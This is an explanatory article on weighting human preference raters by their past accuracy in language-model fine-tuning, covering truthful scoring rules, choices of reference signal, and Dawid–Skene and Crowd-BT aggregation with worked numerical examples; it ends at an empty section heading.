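# Weighting human raters by their past accuracy in online preference learning

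## What rater weighting is for and how the training loop works

Companies that build language models tune them on human judgments. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. After many thousands of comparisons, the developer adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind of answer more often. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that raters may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

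Rater weighting assigns each rater a number, called a weight, and raises or lowers it based on the accuracy of the rater's past judgments. Raters who have been accurate then have more influence on the next batch of training data, while those who give careless or dishonest reports lose influence.

Weighting raters by their past accuracy combines two older lines of work. In statistics, Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records even when nobody knows the patient's true response. In computer science, *How to Use Expert Advice* (1997), by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, studied how to combine the predictions of several advisers, measuring success against the best adviser in the pool. In December 2024, Hao and Duan applied this approach to language-model tuning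 with raters who may misreport on purpose, in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In one comparison from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The record shows that the rater preferred the second answer, but not by how much.

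A reward model turns many such records into scores. It is a model that developers train on raters' comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and it gives every answer a number *r*. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to choices:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters. In classic RLHF, the developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

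Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalized objective and solved it on paper. In the solution, an answer's reward equals, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, how much more probable the tuned model makes that answer than the starting model did, on a logarithmic scale. The constant cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on comparisons directly, by minimizing

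$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the starting model. Before training, the bracket is zero, so the implied chance that the rater prefers $y_w$ is 50%. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

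The formula expects a clear winner and loser. When several raters compare the same pair, their combined judgment is often a probability, such as a 70% chance that the first answer is better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses this probability as a training label. The simplest way to do so is to count the comparison as 70% a win for the first answer and 30% a win for the other. A developer can also round it to a plain win, but this discards the strength of the preference. Often there are no multiple labels to average. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that where human labels are expensive, a pair may have only a single yes-or-no label.

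### The loop in three stages

Rafailov and colleagues trained on a fixed batch of comparisons. Online preference learning instead works in repeated rounds of collecting comparisons, training the model, and having the updated model write new answers to compare. A round might last a week. Rater weighting needs this repetition because a rater's record of accuracy is useful only if that rater comes back.

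Hao and Duan divide each round into three stages.

1. **Raters report.** The current model writes two answers to each of a set of prompts. Each rater has a *belief*, the probability the rater actually holds that the first answer is better, and states a *report*, which may differ from it.
2. **The system averages and trains.** For each comparison the system multiplies every report by its rater's weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. The outcome is the training label, and DPO runs on these labels.
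3. **The system revises the weights.** It compares the reports with a *reference signal*, which is whatever the scheme scores accuracy against, and computes new weights for the next round.

In symbols, with report $\hat p_i$ and weight $w_i$ for rater $i$, the label is

$$\text{label} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rater's influence is determined by their *weight share*, which is their weight divided by the sum of all weights. Doubling every weight therefore changes no labels. All weights start at 1, so the first round is a plain average. Hao and Duan describe current practice as only the reporting and averaging stages, with equal weights throughout. Their update shrinks each weight in proportion to the rater's squared error, and a parameter called the *step size* sets how strongly one round's error changes a weight.

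*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, gives a fuller hypothetical example. A navigation service is asked whether there is congestion on Route A between 5:20 and 5:40 PM, and the two possible answers are that the road is jammed and that it is clear. Drivers report what they believe, and the service trains on the weighted average of their reports. Road sensors later show which drivers were right. The sensor data arrive too late to replace the drivers' reports but in time to revise their weights. Few chatbot prompts can be checked against sensor data, which limits how widely the example applies.

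The weighting affects training only through the labels. The DPO step is unchanged, and the same labels could also be used to train a reward model. When the system can query only one rater per round, Hao and Duan pick that rater at random, with each rater's chance set by their share of the total weight.

### How an exaggerated report moves a plain average

Take one comparison and three raters, A, B and C, whose beliefs that the first answer is better are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3.

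| Situation | A reports | B reports | C reports | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest, equal weights | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| A exaggerates | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| A and C both exaggerate | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.47 |
| A exaggerates, but has weight 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

With honest reports, the label slightly favors the second answer. Rater A wants it nearer to 0.7 and so reports certainty, which makes the label favor the first answer instead. If the developer rounds labels to a win or a loss, A's exaggeration alone reverses the result. Rater C has the same incentive to exaggerate in the other direction, and doing so brings the label back to 0.47, but two of the three reports are now extremes that don't show how strongly those raters lean. Halving A's weight keeps the label below 0.5, although A's exaggeration still moves it from 0.42 to 0.48.

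Hao and Duan give familiar examples of this. A user who rates answers from 0 to 10 may give only zeros and tens to pull the overall rating toward their own view, and weather forecasters have a known "wet bias", meaning they overstate the chance of rain. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single strategic rater can make the trained model arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The proof uses a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that no rater, including this one, cares about. Because this case is constructed, it doesn't show how often such manipulation happens.

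Asking for probabilities is part of what lets raters exaggerate. If raters could only vote for one answer or the other, A would vote for the first answer and could not overstate the preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) has a related formal result: in the limit where raters can misstate only which answer they favor, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a voting rule under which raters gain nothing by lying. Collecting probabilities provides richer data but removes that protection.

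### Proper losses, truthful schemes and regret

To revise a rater's weight, the system needs a penalty for each report. A *proper loss* is a penalty whose expected value, given the rater's belief, is lowest when the rater reports that belief truthfully. Squared error is one example. Suppose a rater believes there is a 0.7 probability that the reference signal will be 1 (first answer better) rather than 0. Under squared error, the rater's expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so the honest report has the lower penalty. Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, is not a proper loss, because the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.0.

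A *truthful scheme* is one under which honest reporting maximizes what the rater is assumed to want. Hao and Duan show that a sensible-looking rule can easily fail to be truthful. Under one such rule, a rater earns a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for a report between 0.2 and 0.5 away, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting 0.6, but 0.6 by reporting 0.8 or more.

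That definition depends on what raters are assumed to want, and papers differ on this. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, assume that advisers want credibility, and find that a truthful method is easy to design when the system's own loss is squared error. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that reputation is relative, so advisers care about their share of the total weight. They show that standard methods can then reward misreporting even with a proper loss. Hao and Duan assume that raters want the largest total weight over all rounds. Rater A in the table instead wanted a particular label.

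*Regret* measures the whole scheme's performance as its total loss minus that of the best single rater, chosen in hindsight. If the labels accumulate a squared error of 22 over 100 rounds and the best rater's reports would have accumulated 18, the regret is 4, or 0.04 per round. Under a good guarantee, regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

Plain averaging offers no such guarantee. If one rater is always right and two are always confidently wrong, the average misses by two thirds every round, a squared error of 0.44. The regret is 44 after 100 rounds and 444 after 1,000, and nothing in the procedure corrects the error. Hao and Duan use a case of this kind to prove their result about averaging. It is a worst case, and a plain average can also beat every individual rater when their mistakes cancel out.

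### Three reasons for a poor record

A rater can have a high loss because they are careless, because they answer strategically, or because their values differ from those behind the reference signal. Suppose three raters each complete ten comparisons.

The careless rater clicks without reading and matches the reference signal on six of the ten comparisons. The strategic rater believes the first answer has a 0.6 probability of winning each comparison, which is correct because it wins six of the ten, but reports 1.0 each time to gain influence. The last rater reads everything and consistently reports a strong preference for short answers, but the reference signal favors the longer answer in four of the ten pairs. This is a *minority rater*, someone honest and consistent whose preferences differ from those of most raters.

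All three raters have an average squared error of 0.4. A rule based only on the loss will cut their weights by the same amount, although one needs to be more attentive, one needs a different incentive (honest reports would have averaged 0.24), and one has done nothing wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some answers reflect no preference, because people asked for an opinion will give one even if they have none. Other answers come from a different reading of the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking the same question twice can expose a rater who has no opinion, but not one who reads "helpful" differently, because that rater will give the same answer both times. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority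 verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the best direct evidence that a rater's record does not reveal its cause. It tests three common filters that use only the raters' answers on two datasets that still contained known spammers: 19 of 123 raters in a set of safety judgments about harmful language, and 40 of 207 in a survey of crowdworkers. Most spammers looked statistically just like genuine raters, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead. On the crowdworker survey, no filter at any setting sorted spammers from genuine raters more accurately than removing nobody.

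Those filters judge raters largely by how their answers compare with other people's, and both datasets concern opinions. If a sensor can establish whether the road was jammed, a rater's poor record mostly means poor information, carelessness or gaming, because different values can't explain it. But a poor record on questions about which of two answers is kinder could also reflect different values.

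## Choosing what a rater's accuracy is measured against

A navigation service can check its drivers' reports against road sensors. Most developers have no comparable measurement, so they must choose a substitute for the right answer before they can score raters. That choice also changes what raters have an incentive to report.

### Raters forecast the reference signal

Suppose a rater wants as much weight as possible. Let $q$ be the probability, by the rater's own estimate, that the reference signal will be 1 (first answer better), and let $r$ be the report. The squared error will be $(1-r)^2$ with probability $q$ and $r^2$ otherwise, so the expected penalty is

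$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The rater's report cannot change the last term. The term $(r-q)^2$ is zero when $r=q$ and positive otherwise. The best report is therefore the rater's forecast of the reference signal, whichever answer the rater prefers.

Proper losses began in meteorology, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Weather forecasters aren't asked which weather they prefer, but raters have both a preference and a forecast, and the two can differ.

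A rater might prefer answer A with 0.9 confidence but expect the reference signal to favor A with probability only 0.3. The rater's expected penalty is 0.57 for reporting 0.9 and 0.21 for reporting 0.3. After 20 one-comparison rounds like this under Hao and Duan's update with a step size of 0.1, the rater's expected weight would be about 0.31 if they always reported their preference and 0.65 if they always reported their forecast of the reference signal. A rater who wants more weight therefore reports 0.3, which moves the training label toward the answer they think is worse.

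That is a problem if the developer wanted the rater's own judgment, because the scheme has given the rater a reason to withhold it. If the developer wants to predict customers' choices and uses them as the reference, 0.3 is the useful number. At a minimum, the question should match the score, so a developer who scores raters against customers' choices should ask "Which answer will customers prefer?" and not "Which do you prefer?"

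The leftover term, $q(1-q)$, is the lowest expected squared error a forecaster can reach, as *U-Calibration* (2023) notes. It is 0.25 when both outcomes of a comparison are equally likely and 0.09 when the rater is 90% sure. An honest rater who is assigned hard comparisons will therefore lose weight faster than an equally good rater who is assigned easy ones, unless everyone judges the same pairs.

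### Five possible reference signals

| Reference signal | Main cost | When it arrives | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified outcome | Sensors or records, then little per question | After the event | Questions about facts that someone later records |
| Later user experience | Following up with users, or simulating what happens to them | After users have acted on the answer | Advice that leads to a purchase or another decision |
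| Expert-labeled test items | Expert time, plus pay for rating pairs with known answers | Immediately | Comparisons with a near-certain answer |
| Other raters | Several raters per comparison | Once the others have reported | Almost any comparison |
| Reward model | Training the model, then almost nothing | Immediately | Comparisons like those in its training data |

A rater's accuracy can be measured against outcomes that are verified later. For their traffic example, Hao and Duan (2026) use the system run by California's transport department, which collects readings from nearly 40,000 detectors in the pavement and releases them to outside companies with a delay. Their other task is judging whether a radio channel is idle, which a receiver can check afterwards by decoding the acknowledgments that devices send after a transmission. They note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks offer no such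 check.

**Later user experience.** People often rate advice highly until they see its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 participants shop with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the chatbot again. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for a model trained on immediate feedback, but barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, for a model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. The first ratings were nearly the same for both models, so a scheme that scored raters against immediate satisfaction would give them little reason to notice misleading advice.

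Real outcomes are hard to collect, partly because letting people act on bad advice to record the result is ethically awkward. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the consequences during training. This makes the signal available sooner, but the reference is then a model's prediction of what would have happened. Real experience is also incomplete, because a customer who acted on one answer can't say how the other would have worked out.

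**Expert-labeled test items.** A developer can mix comparisons with known answers, often called golden questions, into raters' ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend items that have a near-certain answer and look like the other items, and suggest using a few tens of them, up to a hundred. They pick candidates with a reward model, choosing the pairs whose predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Experts can then filter these pairs. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident.

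They also ran an experiment with 90 raters to compare these golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Raters who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining work than those who missed at least one, and this gap was larger than the gap for the attention checks.

Adding test items helps less than one might expect, because a rater who earns a bonus for passing can respond to a more precise test by reducing effort to just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that, in that case, the variance of the pass-or-fail result with $n$ items shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, so going from 25 items to 100 cuts it by a little more than half. Items with near-certain answers also mostly measure attention and reveal little about who judges well when two answers are close.

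**Other raters and reward models** are available for almost any task, but scoring raters by agreement can reward a shared mistake, and a reward model is trained on data from the same people it would be used to score. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a study in which people predicted the box-office revenue of Australian films and earned more for being close to the median prediction. They did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions where they were scored against true outcomes. It isn't clear how well they understood the median rule. The same paper describes another study, on rare events, in which scoring against a stand-in for the truth did as well as scoring against outcomes. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), such a stand-in must be an unbiased estimate of the true probability for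 the scores to reflect accuracy.

### From customers' taste to traffic sensors

In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan assume that the developer puts the tuned model into use and learns from customers' experience which answer is truly preferred, as a yes or no for every prompt. But customers may disagree, and then the "true" preference depends on whose experience the developer records. The paper's simulation uses summaries of Reddit posts as its task, but it doesn't test the assumption because it generates both the raters' preferences and the true preference at random.

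The 2026 paper moves to questions about traffic and radio channels, where physical conditions determine the answer. Both papers use the same rule for updating weights and the same main step in the proof that raters do best by reporting honestly. That step assumes that a rater who prefers the first answer with probability 0.9 also believes the reference signal will favor it with probability 0.9. In the notation above, this means assuming that $q$ equals the rater's preference.

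Moving to checkable questions, such as whether a road is jammed, makes this assumption reasonable. For traffic, it is almost true by definition, since preferring the answer "the road is jammed" with probability 0.9 just means being 90% sure of a jam. For summaries, it is a strong claim about taste, and it fails for anyone who knows their taste is unusual.

### When the reference signal is sometimes wrong

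Sensors fail too. Suppose a reading is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. A driver who believes with probability $P$ that the road is jammed should now forecast the reading instead of the road:

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)=(1-2\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon$$

If one reading in ten is wrong, a driver who is 90% sure of a jam does best to report 0.82. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ moves the best report from the driver's belief $P$ toward 0.5 by $\varepsilon|1-2P|$, which is at most $\varepsilon$.

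Hao and Duan also show that average regret per round grows by at most $2\varepsilon$. A wrong reading changes a squared error by at most 1, so errors change the expected loss by at most $\varepsilon$ per round. The scheme's loss and the best rater's loss can each change by that amount, which gives the factor of two. With 5% of readings wrong, the guarantee on average regret levels off at 0.1 instead of falling to zero. Their calculation leaves out the loss from the shifted reports. Reports shift by at most $\varepsilon$, so including this loss adds at most another $2\varepsilon$. The guarantee is then weaker but still depends on how often the readings are wrong.

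The result requires errors in the reference signal to be independent of the raters' reports. Otherwise a rater could influence the signal, and $q$ would no longer be a fixed number to forecast. For example, an expert might see the rater's report before labeling and follow it one time in five, choosing the first answer with the probability the rater stated, and otherwise label correctly. A rater who is 80% sure then does best by reporting 0.9, because a more confident report makes agreement more likely. A driver's report can't influence a detector in the road, but a rater's report may influence a reference signal made from raters' reports, or a reward model trained on them.

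Independence also rules out errors that repeatedly affect the same people. The minority rater who likes short answers disagreed with the reference signal on four comparisons out of ten. If we treat those four disagreements as errors in the reference, each counts against that rater and in favor of people who like long answers, so the errors won't average out over more rounds.

When errors really are random and the designer knows their rate, a corrected loss can make honest reports best again. This is the idea behind *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018). If both kinds of error are equally likely, the correction is

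$$\text{corrected loss}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{loss against the reading}-\varepsilon\times\text{loss against its opposite}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the road is jammed, and a driver reports a 0.9 chance of a jam. The corrected loss is −0.09 if the sensor is right and 0.91 if it is wrong. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 0.01, exactly the squared error against the truth. When a corrected loss is negative, Hao and Duan's update would raise the driver's weight instead of shrinking it.

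### When accuracy has a meaning

A correction of this kind assumes that there is a true answer that the reference signal can differ from. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what role raters' judgments play, and defines three possible roles.

- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' own beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Designers who disagree with a label have no reason not to overrule it.
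- **Evidence:** raters provide independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Designers would be irrational to ignore it.
- **Authority:** raters have some right to decide how the model behaves because of who they are, whether or not they are correct by some outside standard. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this standing. A random or representative group might, provided the developer agrees to accept its decisions.

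For rater weighting, the consequences differ sharply:

| Role of raters | What an accurate report matches | Suitable reference signal | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' verdict | Labels written by the designers | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Verified outcome or expert label | Is this medication dosage correct? |
| Evidence about a community | The range of views in the community | Survey of a representative sample | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? |
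| Authority | Nothing | None | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

Under extension, the rater who prefers A but reports 0.3 is doing the job properly if 0.3 is an honest forecast of the designers' verdict. Evidence about a community is less straightforward because, as Coyne points out, raters can supply it either by being good at detecting what other people think or by being ordinary members of a representative group. Good detectors should forecast the community's view, and a developer can check their forecasts against a survey. Ordinary members should report their own views, but if the developer then reduces the weight of those who differ from the majority, the group stops being representative.

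When raters have the authority to decide how a model should behave, lowering a rater's weight reduces that person's say without correcting any error. Coyne therefore advises against validating raters by expert labels or by their agreement with one another, both in this case and when raters represent a community's preferences.

In the election example, who won is a fact, and a developer could score raters against the official result. Coyne assigns the question to authority anyway, because the public has a claim to be heard on whether a model should answer or decline. Someone who thinks a model should simply state established facts would treat the same comparison as evidence, so the prompt alone doesn't determine which role applies.

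Many comparisons also mix the roles. A rater asked which answer is more helpful can consider both factual correctness and length, and the choice doesn't reveal which quality decided it. Coyne recommends collecting judgments on such qualities separately. A weighting scheme could likewise keep a separate weight for each quality, so that a poor record on medication dosages wouldn't reduce a rater's influence over tone. Each record would then contain fewer comparisons, so the developer would need longer to tell a poor rater from an unlucky one.

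## Estimating reliability when no correct answers are known

A developer with no sensor readings, expert labels or surveys can still learn something about raters' reliability from how often they agree with each other. A rater who usually agrees with other reliable raters is probably reliable too. Estimates of the raters' reliability and of the correct answers depend on each other, so Dawid and Skene's method alternates between them. It starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to estimate each rater's reliability, uses those estimates to improve the answers, and repeats.

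### The Dawid–Skene model

The model assumes that every comparison has a true label that nobody observes: 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if the second is. Raters vote for one answer and don't state probabilities. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely the rater is to cast each vote given each true label. A rater who tends to favor whichever answer appears first might have this one:

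| True label | Votes for the first answer | Votes for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second answer is better | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Suppose a rater votes for the first answer 60% of the time even when it is wrong, but seldom votes for the second answer by mistake. This rater's vote is weak evidence when it favors the first answer and strong evidence when it favors the second. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

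Let $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ be the probability that rater $j$ votes $k$ when the true label is $t$, let $y_{ij}$ be that rater's vote on comparison $i$, and let $\pi_t$ be the share of comparisons whose true label is $t$. The model looks for the values that make the observed votes most probable, by maximizing the log-likelihood

$$\sum_i \log\left[\sum_{t\in\{0,1\}}\pi_t\prod_{j}C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}\right]$$

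The product runs over the raters who judged comparison $i$. Multiplying their probabilities assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the true label.

The unknown labels make this expression hard to maximize directly, so the method alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation–maximization, or EM. The *expectation step* holds the confusion matrices fixed and computes the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that comparison $i$ has true label $t$:

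$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

The *maximization step* holds these probabilities fixed and re-estimates each confusion matrix by counting votes, with each comparison counted in proportion to $\gamma_{it}$:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbf 1[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i\gamma_{it}},\qquad \pi_t=\frac1N\sum_i\gamma_{it}$$

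The sums for $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ cover the comparisons that rater $j$ judged, and $N$ is the number of comparisons. $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. No pass lowers the likelihood, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum that is not the best solution overall. Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure" way to fit the model.

### Two iterations by hand

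Suppose raters A, B and C vote on five comparisons. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume each rater is equally accurate whichever label is true, and we fix $\pi$ at one half. The maximization step then sets each rater's accuracy to the average probability that their votes were right.

| Comparison | A | B | C | Majority's vote share | Chance majority is right, iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
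| 1 | First | First | First | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Second | Second | Second | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3 | First | Second | First | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | Second | Second | First | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 5 | First | First | Second | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The first step is to treat each answer's vote share as the probability that it is correct. Rater A sided with the majority every time, so A's estimated accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67) / 5 = 0.80. B was alone once and gets 0.73, and C was alone twice and gets 0.67.

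The expectation step now reconsiders each comparison. On comparison 4, A and B chose the second answer and C chose the first. The odds that A and B are right are

$$\frac{0.80}{0.20}\times\frac{0.73}{0.27}\times\frac{0.33}{0.67}\approx 5.5$$

which is a probability of 0.85. On comparison 3 the lone dissenter is B, who has a better record than C, and the odds come to only 2.9, or 0.74.

In the second iteration the accuracies move to 0.87, 0.77 and 0.59. C's dissents now count for less, so confidence rises to 0.94 for comparisons 4 and 5 and stays at 0.74 for comparison 3. A majority vote would have given all three split decisions the same confidence.

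With more iterations, the accuracies approach 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The method ends up treating A as infallible based on five comparisons, which is far too few to justify that estimate.

### Combining votes by log-odds

The expectation step multiplies odds, so on a logarithmic scale it adds them. For a rater with accuracy $a_j$ on both labels, each vote adds or subtracts a fixed weight:

$$w_j=\log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

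When both labels are equally common, the rule adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. A rater who is right half the time has zero weight, and one who is usually wrong has negative weight, so their vote for one answer counts in favor of the other.

Take three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two smaller weights add up to only 0.81, so the most accurate rater always decides the label. Following that rater gives the right label 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote. The other votes still affect confidence. The most accurate rater's answer has a 95% chance of being right if both others agree and 80% if both disagree. Weights proportional to accuracy would lose this advantage, because the two less accurate raters could together outvote the most accurate one (0.6 + 0.6 > 0.9).

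The log-odds rule also differs from the weighted average in Hao and Duan's training loop. If three raters each report a 0.9 chance that the first answer is better, the average is 0.9, but the log-odds rule gives 0.999 because it treats the reports as independent evidence about one fact. That estimate is too high if the raters all relied on the same clue, and the rule makes little sense if they were expressing tastes.

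### A simulation of three voting rules

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared Dawid–Skene with a majority vote and with a simpler weight that a production system had used. This weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 whenever a rater agrees with the weighted majority, falls by 0.1 otherwise, and stays between 0 and 2. The simulation had 1,500 yes-or-no items and 12 raters: five experts with accuracies of 0.85 to 0.97, five mediocre raters at 0.58 to 0.72, and two at 0.35 to 0.50. Each item received three, five or seven votes.

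Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than the majority vote. With three votes per item, the simple weight did no better than the majority vote. It did less than a point better with five votes and about two points better with seven.

This weighting rule did poorly because raters' weights reach the cap too quickly to separate good raters from bad ones. A rater who agrees with the majority 65% of the time gains 0.03 per vote on average, so their weight rises from 1 to the cap of 2 in about 33 votes. In the simulation, with three votes per item, each rater cast about 375 votes. Experts and mediocre raters therefore ended with the same median weight of 2.0, and even the two bad raters reached a median of 1.9. Beskorovainyi recommends using at least a log-odds weight where label accuracy matters.

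The choice also affected models trained on the labels. With three votes per item, the best text classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed items and false alarms) of 0.956 under either the majority vote or the simple weight, and 0.973 under Dawid–Skene. Correct labels would have given 0.997. The task was sorting products, where each item has a right answer, and the simulated raters made errors independently, as Dawid–Skene assumes. Human preferences may not meet either condition.

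### Crowd-BT: learning scores and reliability together

Dawid–Skene treats each comparison as a separate puzzle, which wastes information when the same answers, or similar ones, appear in many comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, replaced the hidden labels with scores from the Bradley–Terry model and called the result Crowd-BT. Rater $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. The chance that this rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is a mixture of the Bradley–Terry probability and its reverse:

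$$P_k(i\succ j)=\eta_k\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_j-r_i)$$

If $S_k$ is the set of pairs in which rater $k$ preferred $i$ to $j$, the joint log-likelihood of all scores and reliabilities is

$$L(r,\eta)=\sum_k\sum_{(i,j)\in S_k}\log\left[\eta_k\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_j-r_i)\right]$$

Chen and colleagues fit the model by adjusting the scores while holding the reliabilities fixed, then adjusting the reliabilities while holding the scores fixed. They also give every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against a dummy item to keep the scores finite when comparisons are sparse.

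With $\eta_k=1$ the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With $\eta_k=0.5$ the rater's votes have a probability of one half whatever the scores are, so the votes don't affect the estimated scores. With $\eta_k=0$ every vote counts in reverse. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes the model as a combination of Dawid–Skene and Bradley–Terry, and points out that a fully reliable rater need not always pick the higher-scoring answer. When two answers have equal scores, every rater is equally likely to choose either one, so disagreement on a close pair doesn't lower anyone's estimated reliability.

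Shared scores also remove the need for several votes on each pair. In simulations with 100 items and 4,000 votes, Chen and colleagues' method, Crowd-BT, ordered about 95% of item pairs correctly when each sampled pair got one vote, and 80% when 200 pairs got 20 votes each. In a test with real raters, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of passage pairs correctly, and plain Bradley–Terry ordered 68.2% correctly. The gain was small, perhaps because most of these raters were already good.

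A common alternative gives each rater a noise parameter inside the formula:

$$P_k(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(\beta_k(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

A rater with $\beta_k$ near zero votes almost at random, and one with a larger value follows the scores more closely. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses models of both kinds to combine human judgments. The two kinds differ in how a rater's errors depend on the gap between the answers. Suppose a Crowd-BT rater has $\eta=0.8$ and another rater has $\beta=0.5$. When the better answer leads by one point, they pick it with similar probabilities, 0.64 and 0.62. When it leads by five points, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.92. The Crowd-BT rater resembles someone who sometimes clicks without reading, while the other resembles someone who reads everything but misses fine differences.

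In both models, a rater has one reliability for all prompts. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly, and they describe extensions in which $\beta_k$ varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

For language models, the reward model's output can replace the fixed scores $r_i$ and $r_j$. Training then adjusts the reward model and the raters' parameters together. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot tasks. It uses the noise-parameter version and allows $\beta_k$ to go negative for raters who consistently choose the worse option.

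### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

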